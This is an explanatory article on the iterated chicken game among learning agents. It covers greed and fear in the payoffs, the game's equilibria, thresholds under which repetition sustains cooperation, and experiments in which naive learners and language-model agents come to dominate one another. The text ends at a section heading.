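# The iterated chicken game: greed, defection and cooperation among learning agents

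## What is the iterated chicken game, and why is defection in it driven by greed?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player chooses to swerve or go straight. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one driver swerves, that driver is the "chicken" and the other wins. If both swerve, nobody wins and nobody gets hurt. If neither swerves, both may die. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published a study of the game in 1966, and political scientists and economists use it as a model of brinkmanship, in which each side in a conflict risks a disaster that neither wants, hoping that the other will back down. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove. In their version, two animals contest a resource, and a fight would do them more harm than the resource would do them good.

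In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly. Here the players are learning agents, programs that change how they play in response to their payoffs. Two such agents may settle into steady mutual swerving, one may come to dominate the other, or they may crash repeatedly. The outcome depends a good deal on how each agent learns. Chicken is useful for studying this because it removes self-protection, one of the two usual reasons for not cooperating. A player can't protect itself by going straight, since it gets the worst payoff in the game if the other player also goes straight.

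### The payoffs

A player can get one of four payoffs, which researchers label T ("temptation"), R ("reward"), S ("sucker's payoff") and P ("punishment"). These terms come from the prisoner's dilemma (*The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, 2024). The table below shows a player's payoff for each combination of actions, using the numbers from an experiment on learning agents in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021).

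| Own action | Other player swerves (C) | Other player goes straight (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve (C) | R = 30 | S = 0 |
| Go straight (D) | T = 40 | P = −30 |

A game with two such actions is chicken whenever T > R > S > P. Swerving counts as cooperation (C) and going straight as defection (D), because both players prefer mutual swerving to a crash, but each would rather go straight while the other swerves. The differences between the payoffs determine how much a player can gain and how much it risks by defecting, and they vary widely between experiments.

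### Greed and fear

Suppose a player somehow knew what the other was about to do. If the other is going to swerve, going straight brings T instead of R, a gain of 40 − 30 = 10. If the other is going to go straight, then going straight as well brings P instead of S, a "gain" of −30 − 0 = −30. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), call the first difference greed and the second fear:

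- greed = T − R, the incentive to exploit a cooperator;
- fear = P − S, the incentive to avoid exploitation by a defector.

In chicken, greed is positive and fear is negative, so the possibility that the opponent will defect is a reason to swerve rather than to defect in self-defence. The more likely a player thinks its opponent is to go straight, the stronger its reason to swerve, and a player who is certain of it should swerve.

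Hutter's prisoner's dilemma differs from his chicken game only in P, which rises from −30 to 10, while T, R and S stay at 40, 30 and 0. Greed is still 10, but fear is now also 10, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In a stag hunt, only fear gives a reason to defect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is −1, so a player gains nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates, but fear is 1, so a player who distrusts its partner has a reason to defect.

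Removing greed from chicken shows that it drives defection. If T in Hutter's chicken is lowered from 40 to 29, just below R, swerving becomes the better action against a swerver (30 rather than 29) and remains the better action against a player who goes straight (0 rather than −30), so no dilemma is left. The same change turns his prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because defecting is still better against a defector (10 rather than 0). A remedy that addresses only greed can therefore remove the dilemma in chicken completely but solve only part of the problem in the prisoner's dilemma.

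The distinction between greed and fear predates the work on learning agents. Social scientists broke the prisoner's dilemma into payoff differences to find out which ones hindered cooperation. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a 2016 study of cooperation among organisations, connects this decomposition with Rapoport's index of cooperation. It also adds a third quantity, the value of exchange, R − P, which is what each player loses in moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The study uses "greed" and "fear" only for payoff differences, not for feelings. This restriction matters even more with software, where calling an agent's defection greedy identifies the payoff difference that rewards it but implies nothing about what, if anything, the agent wants.

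In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache used greed and fear to classify the three dilemmas while studying how simple learners behave in them. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied the classification to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from reward by trial and error. They objected that cooperation is a single indivisible act in the payoff table of a game like chicken, whereas in life it usually takes many acts over time, so "cooperative" describes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) better than any single move. They therefore introduced sequential social dilemmas and tested agents in two of them, one about gathering fruit and one about hunting in a pack.

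Iterated chicken partly answers this complaint. The agent still makes one indivisible choice each round, but it learns a policy that covers many rounds and can be cooperative after some histories and aggressive after others. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore also classifies repeated payoff-table games as sequential social dilemmas.

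### Best responses and the three equilibria of a single round

Players rarely know what their opponent will do, so let q be the probability that the opponent swerves. Then

- swerving yields qR + (1 − q)S on average;
- going straight yields qT + (1 − q)P on average.

Subtracting the expected payoff of swerving from that of going straight gives the advantage of going straight, q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S). This is the sum of greed, T − R, and fear, P − S, each weighted by the probability of the situation where it applies. With Hutter's numbers, it equals 10q − 30(1 − q), or 40q − 30. Going straight is better when q is above 0.75, swerving is better when it is below, and the player is indifferent at exactly 0.75.

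A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing its own while the other's stays the same. A single round of chicken has three. Two of them are one-sided outcomes, in which one player goes straight and the other swerves. The player going straight gets 40 and has no reason to swerve, and the swerver gets 0 but would get −30 by going straight. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 30 to 40 by going straight. A crash is not an equilibrium either, since either player could move from −30 to 0 by swerving.

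In the third equilibrium both players choose at random, and each swerves with the probability that leaves the other indifferent:

(S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)) = 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75.

If both do this independently, they both swerve in 56.25% of rounds, exactly one swerves in 37.5%, and they crash in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Each player averages 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 0 = 22.5, which is more than the 20 a player would average if a coin toss decided who dominated whom, but less than the 30 each would get if both always swerved.

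Oddly, a worse crash leaves both players better off, provided they play this equilibrium. If P is −300 rather than −30, the swerving probability rises from 0.75 to about 0.97 and the average payoff rises to about 29. But the equilibrium is fragile, because a small deviation can lead to a one-sided outcome. With P at −30, if one player swerves 76% of the time rather than 75%, the other's best response is always to go straight, and the first player's best response to that is always to swerve.

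The payoffs don't determine which player should yield, because the game is symmetric. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium.

### What repetition adds

When the game repeats, a player can base its next move on what has happened so far. The simplest way to do this is with a memory-one policy, which uses only the previous round. The policy has five probabilities of swerving, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first). A player who swerves in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move has the policy (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), while one who always goes straight has five zeros. In the 2022 study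 *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, players start with random memory-one policies and then revise them.

Language models have such policies even before anyone trains them to play. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the five swerving probabilities of a small model while changing only the letters that stood for the two actions. With one pair of letters, the model swerved with probability 0.61 in the first round and at least 0.82 after every outcome. With another pair, it swerved with probability 0.24 in the first round, 0.47 after both players swerved, 0.11 after a crash, and 0.02 after it went straight and the other player swerved. The payoffs were identical, so the model's starting policy depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of letters. The starting policy can matter a great deal because the game has two opposite equilibria.

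Once both players have fixed their memory-one policies, the average course of play follows by multiplication. Suppose that the first player swerved in the last round and the second went straight. The first now swerves with the probability that its policy gives for CD, and the second with the probability that its own policy gives for DC, because the second sees the same round from the other side. The product of the two is the chance that both swerve next. Doing this for all four outcomes gives a four-by-four matrix M of transition probabilities. If v is the list of outcome probabilities in the first round and r the list of payoffs (R, S, T, P), a player's average payoff is

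(1 − γ) · v · (I − γM)⁻¹ · r,

where I is the identity matrix and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting means that a payoff k rounds in the future counts for γ to the power k as much as a payoff now. Hutter sets γ at 0.99 in the iterated version of his experiment, so the whole of the future weighs 99 times as much as the present round.

In the repeated game, a player facing a swerver can still gain 10 by going straight now. But if that makes the opponent behave worse afterwards, a loss of only about 0.1 in each later round cancels the gain. An agent that goes straight whenever it pays in the current round may therefore fail to maximise its total payoff. It is less clear how far this helps cooperation, because an opponent who retaliates by going straight may cause a crash, and each crash leaves the retaliator 30 worse off than giving way.

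Repetition also adds a motive for going straight that a single round lacks. An agent may keep going straight against an opponent who does the same, losing 30 each time, if it can expect the opponent to give way eventually. It then stands to gain T − S, or 40 a round, the difference between dominating and being dominated. This motive is closer to greed with a longer horizon than to fear as defined, since the agent would be safer swerving, but T − R no longer measures its size.

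A memory-one player can respond to its opponent during a repeated game without learning anything. Its five probabilities stay the same, and the last outcome determines which one it uses. Learning happens when an update changes the probabilities themselves. Hutter describes earlier experiments on the prisoner's dilemma as having two levels of iteration, an inner one in which the agents play many rounds with their parameters frozen and an outer one in which they learn. A record of moves may not show whether an agent that "hits back" is following a retaliatory policy it already has or has learned over several updates to go straight more often.

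### Three experimental versions

Most of the evidence discussed here on how learning agents play chicken comes from three experiments, which use the same payoff ordering but differ in most other ways.

The main game in Hutter's paper (2020, revised 2021) is a single round of chicken, not a repeated game. His agents are transparent to each other, so each can predict how the other will play against it. An agent's policy has four parts: how often it acts on a prediction, and how likely it is to swerve when it acts without one, when it predicts that the opponent will swerve, and when it predicts that the opponent will go straight. Since two agents could go on predicting each other forever, each must act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. The agents play one round, update their policies, and play again, usually for 1,000 updates. Predicting an opponent's move is similar to remembering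 it, so in an appendix Hutter runs the iterated game, with one round of memory, for comparison. However, a player with memory can also respond to its own last move, which his predicting agents don't do.

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) made the payoff for a crash far worse. Instead of sampling moves, they calculate the expected payoff of the two policies exactly. Both agents then update, and the cycle repeats 100 times. Their method, M-FOS, takes both players' latest policies as input and outputs its next policy. For the prisoner's dilemma, their slides show a memory-one policy whose states are the start of the game and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The set-up for chicken is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives a discount factor of 0.96 for each of the other two payoff-table games but none for chicken, and Lu and colleagues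 don't specify whether a chicken policy depends on the previous round. If it doesn't, the only repetition in their version is the cycle of updates.

Garcia Segura and colleagues replaced these small policies with a language model, Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. The prompt lists the payoffs for two actions called S and G, without mentioning cars or chicken, and the model must answer with one of the two letters. The agent loses 6 points for any other reply, one more than for a crash. Their basic agent is a naive learner, which improves its own payoff while treating its opponent as fixed. It sees only what both players did in the previous round. The other type of agent, a shaper, learns to influence how its opponent learns. It also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, and it updates only after its opponent has updated several times. A game lasts 20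 rounds, and later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

| | Hutter | Lu and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs T, R, S, P | 40, 30, 0, −30 | 1, 0, −1, −100 | 3, 2, 1, −5 |
| Greed, T − R | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from crashing instead of swerving, S − P | 30 | 99 | 6 |
| Swerving probability in the mixed equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.99 | about 0.86 |
| What the agent observes | A prediction of the opponent's move; in the iterated version, the previous round | For M-FOS, both players' latest policies | The previous round; for the shaper, also a count of past outcomes |
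| When it updates | After every round; in the iterated version, after every repeated game | After each evaluation of the two policies, 100 times | Naive learner: after each 20-round game; shaper: after five such games |

In all three versions, greed is small compared with the loss from a crash. A player should go straight only if it thinks the odds that its opponent will swerve are better than 3 to 1 in Hutter's version, 6 to 1 in that of Garcia Segura and colleagues, and 99 to 1 in that of Lu and colleagues. We would expect a cautious agent to swerve nearly always in the last version, so frequent crashes there are better evidence that agents misjudge their opponents than that the temptation is large.

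The absolute size of the payoffs also affects learning, though not the equilibria. Many of these agents learn by following the gradient of their expected payoff, so multiplying every payoff by ten makes their steps ten times larger at the same learning rate. Hutter chose large payoff differences so that an agent's calculations about its opponent's next step would have a noticeable effect.

Different behaviour can also produce the same average score. In the version of Lu and colleagues, a player who crashes once in 100 rounds of otherwise mutual swerving averages −1 instead of 0, the same as a player who always swerves against an opponent who always goes straight. In both this version and that of Garcia Segura and colleagues, R is exactly halfway between T and S, so the players' combined payoff is the same whether both swerve or one dominates the other completely. Domination lowers the combined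 payoff only in Hutter's version, where the pair gets 60 if both swerve and 40 if only one does.

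## What would count as cooperation, and can repetition sustain it?

A pair of agents that never crashes has avoided the worst outcome in chicken, but perhaps only because one of them always gives way. Three arrangements have a better claim to count as cooperation: both players swerve in every round, they take turns going straight, or they obey a shared signal for one of them to yield. Of these, mutual swerving has the highest payoff in Hutter's game but is also the hardest to keep up. The thresholds and frequencies below are calculated from the published payoffs and scores, not taken from the papers.

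### Swerving together or taking turns

Players who take turns each receive T in one round and S in the next, so they average (T + S)/2. Players who both swerve receive R every time, so mutual swerving beats turn-taking only if R > (T + S)/2. Hutter notes that researchers often add this condition to the definition of a social dilemma. His payoffs meet it (30 against 20), but if T were 70 instead of 40, turn-taking would average 35 and would be better than mutual swerving. In the versions of Lu and colleagues and of Garcia Segura and colleagues, R is halfway between T and S, so a pair that takes turns does as well as a pair that always swerves. It would therefore be odd to count only the pair that always swerves as cooperating.

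Turn-taking also needs no punishment to sustain it. In every round, the players play one of the one-sided equilibria of the single-round game, so neither gains by breaking the schedule, however little it values future payoffs.

Turn-taking is hard to start because both players want to go straight first. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, analysed a way for players who can't communicate to settle who goes first. Each player randomises independently until a round in which exactly one of them goes straight. From then on, each copies what the other did in the previous round, so the roles swap every time. If either breaks the pattern, both go back to randomising. Lau and Mui found that this can be an equilibrium at any discount factor in games like chicken, where the outcomes in which one player goes straight and the other swerves are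 already equilibria of a single round.

Their result covers only versions of chicken in which T + S > 2R, so it applies to none of the three experiments. If two players kept randomising at the 0.75 of Hutter's mixed equilibrium, a one-sided round would come up 37.5% of the time, so the wait for one would average fewer than three rounds. Lau and Mui found that a more unequal split between the two roles doesn't always make both players more stubborn and the wait longer in chicken, though one might expect it to.

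People can learn to take turns. Lau and Mui cite three laboratory studies of related games, from 1992 to 2005, in which players at first failed to coordinate and later alternated, often round by round. The evidence on software is mixed. *How individuals learn to take turns* (2005) proposed a reinforcement-learning model of how players come to alternate in a two-person route-choice game, in which they repeat what worked and change what didn't. GPT-4 did worse in a 2025 experiment on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it chose its own preferred option in every round instead of alternating, as people typically do. Having it predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved coordination significantly. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the result is a poor guide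 to current models.

### Threats that keep both players swerving

Mutual swerving isn't an equilibrium of a single round, so it can last in the repeated game only if defecting lowers a player's later payoffs. How much those later payoffs matter depends on the discount factor γ, which *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) interprets as the probability that the interaction continues. The critical discount factor is the lowest γ at which a given threat deters defection.

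Suppose both players swerve until one of them goes straight, and from then on the offender swerves in every round while the other goes straight. The offender gets T once and S ever after, a discounted average of (1 − γ)T + γS. A player who had gone on swerving would have averaged R. Defection therefore doesn't pay if

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

This threshold is 10/40 = 0.25 for Hutter's payoffs and 0.5 for those of Lu and colleagues. Both are easy to meet, since a game that continues with probability 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average, and Hutter's iterated version uses a discount factor of 0.99. No other punishment can lower the threshold, because this one already holds the offender to S, which *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) identifies as the payoff that a player of chicken can guarantee itself by swerving.

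The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, as a test of credibility that requires the rest of the plan to be an equilibrium whatever has happened so far. A punishment that makes the offender swerve in every later round passes this test, because the one-sided outcome is an equilibrium of each round on its own.

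A threat that both players will crash forever after a defection fails the test, because once the crashes began, either player could do better by swerving and getting S instead of P. The threat wouldn't deter anyone more strongly either, because an offender whose opponent is committed to going straight can swerve. The threshold above therefore doesn't include P, and making the crash worse doesn't lower it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, so players can credibly threaten it.

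Roemheld states a general version of this reasoning, the folk theorem. If a single round has an equilibrium that both players like less than some other outcome, they can sustain the other outcome by threatening to return to that equilibrium, provided γ is close enough to 1. In chicken, neither one-sided equilibrium can threaten both players, because one of them gets T. The mixed equilibrium can, but it is a mild punishment. Each player gets 22.5 instead of 30 in Hutter's game, and −0.01 instead of 0 in Lu and colleagues' game. The thresholds for γ therefore rise to 0.57 and 0.99.

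A strong punishment must therefore depend on who defected, and a player with a memory-one policy has trouble keeping track of that. A player who has just defected and a player who has just carried out a round of punishment both remember going straight while the other swerved. The punishment requires the defector to start swerving and the punisher to keep going straight, but a memory-one policy gives both the same probability of swerving.

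### Tit-for-tat and the threat of a single crash

Tit-for-tat, which swerves first and then copies the opponent's last move, does fit into one round of memory. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players goes straight once and then returns to copying. The other player retaliates in the next round, just as the offender swerves. Then they swap roles, and so on indefinitely. The offender has in effect started turn-taking and given itself the first turn, for a discounted average of (T + γS)/(1 + γ). This is no better than R if

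γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The threshold is 10/30, or 1/3, for Hutter's payoffs. It is 1 for those of Lu and colleagues, so tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in their game at any discount factor below 1. Turn-taking yields as much as mutual swerving in that game, so going first benefits a player who discounts the future. At a discount factor of 0.96, which they used for their other two payoff-table games, the gain is about 0.02 a round.

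Even where tit-for-tat deters defection, its threat to retaliate isn't credible. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* makes this point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a pair of tit-for-tat players is a Nash equilibrium but fails Selten's test of subgame perfection. In chicken, a wronged player who retaliates starts an alternation that averages (T + γS)/(1 + γ), while one who forgives gets R from then on. Above the threshold, forgiving yields more. In Hutter's game with a discount factor of 0.99, it yields 30 a round instead of about 20.

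Mistakes are a bigger problem in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. One mistake makes two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and a second may set off a run of crashes that lasts until someone makes a third. If both players make independent mistakes at the same rate, however low, they end up spending a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Their average payoff is then 20 in Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, 10 in his chicken game, and −25 in the chicken game of Lu and colleagues.

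A threat to crash once, however, can be credible. Roemheld mentions win-stay, lose-shift alongside tit-for-tat among the strategies that did well in computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. A player using it repeats its last move after receiving T or R and changes it after receiving S or P. In chicken, if one of two such players defects, the defector keeps going straight and the victim switches to going straight. They crash once, and both then return to swerving. Either player could swerve instead, but this would only delay both the crash and the return to mutual swerving by a round, so crashing immediately is worthwhile if γ is at least (S − P)/(R − P). This threshold is 0.5 in Hutter's game and 0.99 in that of Lu and colleagues, where the crash is much worse. Against an opponent who always goes straight, a player using win-stay, lose-shift does badly because it alternates between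 yielding and crashing.

| What follows a defection | Hutter | Lu and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offender swerves permanently | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both play the mixed equilibrium | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| One crash, then mutual swerving | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

These critical discount factors assume a game without a fixed end, but the game of Garcia Segura and colleagues ends after 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round rules out cooperation between rational players. They will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This argument doesn't carry over to chicken, because it requires the single round to have only one equilibrium and chicken has three. Two players could swerve together for 18 rounds and then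 take one turn each at going straight, on the understanding that anyone who defects earlier must swerve for the rest of the game. A player who defected in round 18 would gain 1 point in that round and lose 2 over the last two rounds. A naive learner in that experiment couldn't follow such a plan, because it observes only the previous round and not how many rounds are left.

Repetition can thus sustain mutual swerving at modest discount factors. But, as Roemheld stresses, the folk theorem shows only that players can reach such an equilibrium, not that they will. Permanent domination is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the discount factor.

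### A signal that tells one player to yield

Robert Aumann introduced a third possibility in 1974, the correlated equilibrium. A device picks an outcome at random, with probabilities that both players know, and each player is privately told only its own move. The players are free to disobey. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can expect to gain by disobeying any instruction while the other obeys.

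Suppose the device picks mutual swerving with probability x and each one-sided outcome with probability y, and never picks a crash. A player told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, so it is happy to obey. A player told to swerve doesn't know what the other has been told. Disobeying gains T − R if the other is also swerving and loses S − P if the other is going straight. Obeying is therefore at least as good if

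x(T − R) ≤ y(S − P).

With Hutter's payoffs this becomes 10x ≤ 30y, so mutual swerving can be at most three times as likely as each one-sided outcome. Since x + 2y = 1, the average payoff is highest at x = 0.6 and y = 0.2. Each player then averages 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 26. This is more than the 22.5 of the mixed equilibrium or the 20 of turn-taking, and it requires neither repetition nor punishment. A player told to swerve puts the chance that the other is swerving at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which makes the expected payoffs of swerving and going straight equal. The instructions must be private, because if both players could see that the device had picked mutual swerving, each would want to go straight.

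A public coin toss that decides who yields is also a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player an expected score of 20 in Hutter's game. Turn-taking works in much the same way, with odd and even rounds replacing heads and tails. In the game of Lu and colleagues, a signal could support mutual swerving about 98% of the time, but the average score would still be 0, only 0.01 better than in the mixed equilibrium.

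Learning agents need some common source of information to correlate their actions, and predicting each other doesn't necessarily provide one. Hutter notes that his agents' final action probabilities are not correlated. The chance of a crash is then the product of the two players' chances of going straight, so they can avoid all crashes only if one of them always swerves. A past round that both players remember could serve as a common signal, as could an outside device. A mediator changes the game more, because it acts for the players instead of only advising them.

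### Inferring outcomes from average scores

Many experiments report only an average payoff, which may fit several different outcomes. In the game of Lu and colleagues, two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 each, and two naive learners averaged 0 to two decimal places. A score near 0 could mean that both agents always swerve, that they take turns swerving, or that one dominates the other in every run and the average mixes the dominators' +1 with the swervers' −1. The M-FOS pair's −0.01 is also the payoff at the mixed equilibrium. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times but reported no outcome frequencies, so the score alone doesn't establish that M-FOS agents learned to swerve together.

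Their scores do reveal how often the agents crashed. The two players' payoffs add up to 0 after mutual swerving, 0 after a one-sided outcome, and −200 after a crash. Dividing the summed score by −200 therefore gives the frequency of crashes:

- Two M-FOS agents sum to −0.02, so they crashed about 0.01% of the time.
- An M-FOS agent (0.97) and a naive learner (−1.03) sum to −0.06, or 0.03%.
- Two agents using LOLA, an update rule that takes the opponent's next learning step into account, averaged −85.96 each. They sum to −171.92, or 86%.

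A player dominates a round when it goes straight and its opponent swerves. The gap between two players' average scores is T − S, or 2, multiplied by the difference between the shares of rounds each dominated. M-FOS finished 2.00 ahead of the naive learner, so it must have dominated practically every round. A smaller gap would be ambiguous. A player 0.54 ahead might have dominated 27% of rounds and swerved together with its opponent in the rest, or it might have dominated 63.5% and been dominated in 36.5%. In general, two average scores can't determine the four outcome frequencies, because three of the frequencies can vary freely and the scores provide only two equations.

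The frequency of crashes can't be inferred in the same way from Hutter's payoffs, because mutual swerving gives a higher combined score than domination. An average of 20 fits complete domination, but it also fits mutual swerving in five rounds out of six and a crash in the sixth. The spread between runs can help to tell these apart. Hutter reports that LOLA agents that assumed their opponent took a fairly small learning step averaged 22.50 ± 3.56 over 100 runs. The mean equals the mixed equilibrium payoff, but if every run had ended at that equilibrium, the expected payoffs would have been the same and the error bar would have been close to zero. If instead each run ended with one of the four outcomes, and either agent was equally likely to dominate, the mean and error bar imply mutual swerving in about a quarter of runs, domination in nearly all the rest, and almost no crashes. With a larger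 assumed step, the average was 19.94 ± 4.02, which is what one would expect if every run ended in domination, with either agent equally likely to get the 40 and leave the other with 0. Hutter also plots the probabilities of all four outcomes for pairs of identical agents, which makes such inferences largely unnecessary.

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) show that measures of fairness have similar blind spots. They studied agents competing for a prize that only one can win outright in each episode. A common measure divides the lowest total payoff by the highest, counting only agents with a positive payoff. An agent that earns nothing is left out, so complete domination by one of two players can score as perfectly fair. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead check whether each agent wins once within short runs of consecutive episodes. With two agents, their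 strictest measure gives 1 for perfect alternation and 0 for complete domination.

By these measures, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, took turns less well than agents that moved at random, even though their payoff-based fairness often exceeded 0.9. For agents without memory of the previous episode, the shortfall on one measure grew from 20% with two agents to 92% with ten. This isn't strong evidence about chicken, because in the two-agent version an agent that yields gets nothing, as do two agents that collide. S therefore equals P, and yielding is no better than colliding in that episode. The comparison with random play is still worth copying, since random agents also get fairly high fairness scores.

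An experiment on iterated chicken should report the frequencies of all four outcomes separately for each run, because pooling the runs can make permanent domination look like turn-taking. To show turn-taking, it should also report the order of outcomes, such as how often a round in which only one agent swerves is followed by a round in which only the other does. If play depends on future payoffs, readers also need the discount factor or the number of rounds to judge whether the agents had any incentive to keep swerving.

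## What happens when two learners ignore each other's learning?

Whether learning agents reach mutual swerving or turn-taking depends on how they learn. A naive learner adjusts its policy to improve its own payoff, treating its opponent's policy as fixed. When two naive learners play chicken, one usually ends up dominating the other, and a tiny difference at the start can determine which one. The worked examples below are calculated from the update rules and published payoffs, except for reported experimental results.

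### The naive update

Take the simplest possible policy, a single probability of swerving. If a player swerves with probability p and its opponent with probability q, the player's average payoff is p times the payoff of swerving plus 1 − p times the payoff of going straight. The slope with respect to p is therefore the difference between those two payoffs:

(S − P) − q((S − P) + (T − R)).

A naive learner multiplies the slope by a learning rate and adds the result to p, keeping p between 0 and 1. With Hutter's payoffs, the slope is 30 − 40q. The learner therefore swerves more often if its opponent swerves less than 75% of the time, and less often if its opponent swerves more than that.

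The player's own probability p doesn't appear in the slope, so only the opponent's behaviour determines which way the player moves. A player that goes straight more often will push its opponent towards swerving, but a naive learner's update leaves out this effect because the slope is calculated with q held fixed.

### How a small difference decides who yields

Suppose two naive learners, A and B, start with swerving probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and both have a learning rate of 0.005.

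| Update | A's swerving probability | B's swerving probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.643 |
| 8 | 0.751 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.661 |
| 15 | 0.895 | 0.587 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.479 |
| 28 | 1 | 0 |

For the first eight updates both players swerve more and more often, which can look like learning to cooperate. By then A's probability of swerving has passed 0.75, which makes going straight the better action for B. B starts to swerve less, which gives A even more reason to swerve. By the 28th update A always swerves and B never does. A, which began slightly more cooperative, now gets 0 a round while B gets 40.

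Until one player's probability of swerving reaches 0 or 1, each update brings the players' average probability a fifth closer to 0.75 and widens the gap between their probabilities by a fifth. The mixed equilibrium, where both swerve 75% of the time, is therefore a saddle point, which attracts the players from one direction and repels them in another. Two players with exactly the same starting probability would settle there. If they differed by only 0.0002, a hundredth of the table's gap, they would still separate, about 25 updates later than the players in the table.

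*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) analyses this update for two-player, two-action games in the limit of very small steps. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, it finds that the players' probabilities circle if the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix are imaginary and diverge if they are real. In Hutter's chicken game the eigenvalues are 40 and −40. The positive one governs the gap between the players' probabilities, which grows, and the negative one governs the distance of their average from 0.75, which shrinks, so play diverges until it reaches a one-sided outcome. The paper also shows that if the players' policies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, so naive learners of this simple kind cannot settle on mutual swerving or permanent crashing.

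Learning rates can matter as much as starting points. If A learns twice as fast as B and both start at 0.5, A passes 0.75 first and ends up yielding. If both start at 0.9, A falls below 0.75 first and ends up dominating. Learning faster therefore hurts against an opponent who starts out aggressive but helps against one who starts out accommodating.

### Experiments with naive learners

Hutter's naive learners (2020, revised 2021) behaved as the calculation predicts, even though their policies had four parts and they could predict each other's moves. One learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve, for an average payoff of (T + S)/2 = 20. Hutter found that small differences in the initial parameters decided which player went straight. He set those parameters at random, with every probability starting close to 0.5, and each player was equally likely to dominate.

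Garcia Segura and colleagues (2025) found the same result with language models. They trained ten pairs of Gemma 2 copies, each pair from a different random seed, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move a policy. Each trained pair then played 100 games. Every pair had settled into one of the two one-sided outcomes. Each player averaged 2.00 ± 0.58 across the ten seeds, as one would expect if each dominated in five of them.

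The spread rules out mutual swerving, which would also average 2. The two copies started from the same model, so chance events in their sampled games presumably made them behave differently. Two identical naive updates favour neither player, whereas an agent that learns to steer its opponent can get the better role every time.

Something similar happens when agents have to avoid a literal collision. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes two agents trained to reach targets on opposite sides of a space without running into each other. One agent learned to move straight across while the other learned to get out of its way, although the layout was symmetric and the fair solution was for both to step aside a little. Neither could then do better by changing its behaviour alone. These agents had no payoff table, so domination isn't limited to games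 with two labelled actions.

The two naive learners in Lu and colleagues (2022) averaged 0. We can't tell from this average whether they swerved together, but their large updates make that more likely than one might expect. Suppose each agent's policy is a single swerving probability, which a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve) computes from a number the agent adjusts. If both agents start at a probability of 0.5, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.25, the first update at a learning rate of 1 adds 0.25 × (99 − 50) = 12.25 to each agent's number. Both swerving probabilities then jump to 0.999995.

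At that point each agent could gain by going straight, but the sigmoid is so flat that further updates hardly change its behavior. The agents would need roughly 200,000 updates to drift back to the mixed equilibrium at 0.99, and the experiment lasts 100. If the assumptions hold, most pairs swerved together because the −100 crash penalty made their first update very large, and they then got stuck. The same kind of agent with Hutter's payoffs and learning rate would move from 0.5 only to about 0.92, where later updates could still change its behavior. So a very large crash penalty may make naive learners keep swerving together, even though mutual swerving isn't an equilibrium.

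Lu and colleagues also tested M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy and then updates as a naive learner does. Against an ordinary naive learner, it averaged 0.27 and its opponent averaged −0.27. The two differed only in how their starting policies were chosen, so this is direct evidence that the starting point matters in chicken.

### Q-learning and exploration

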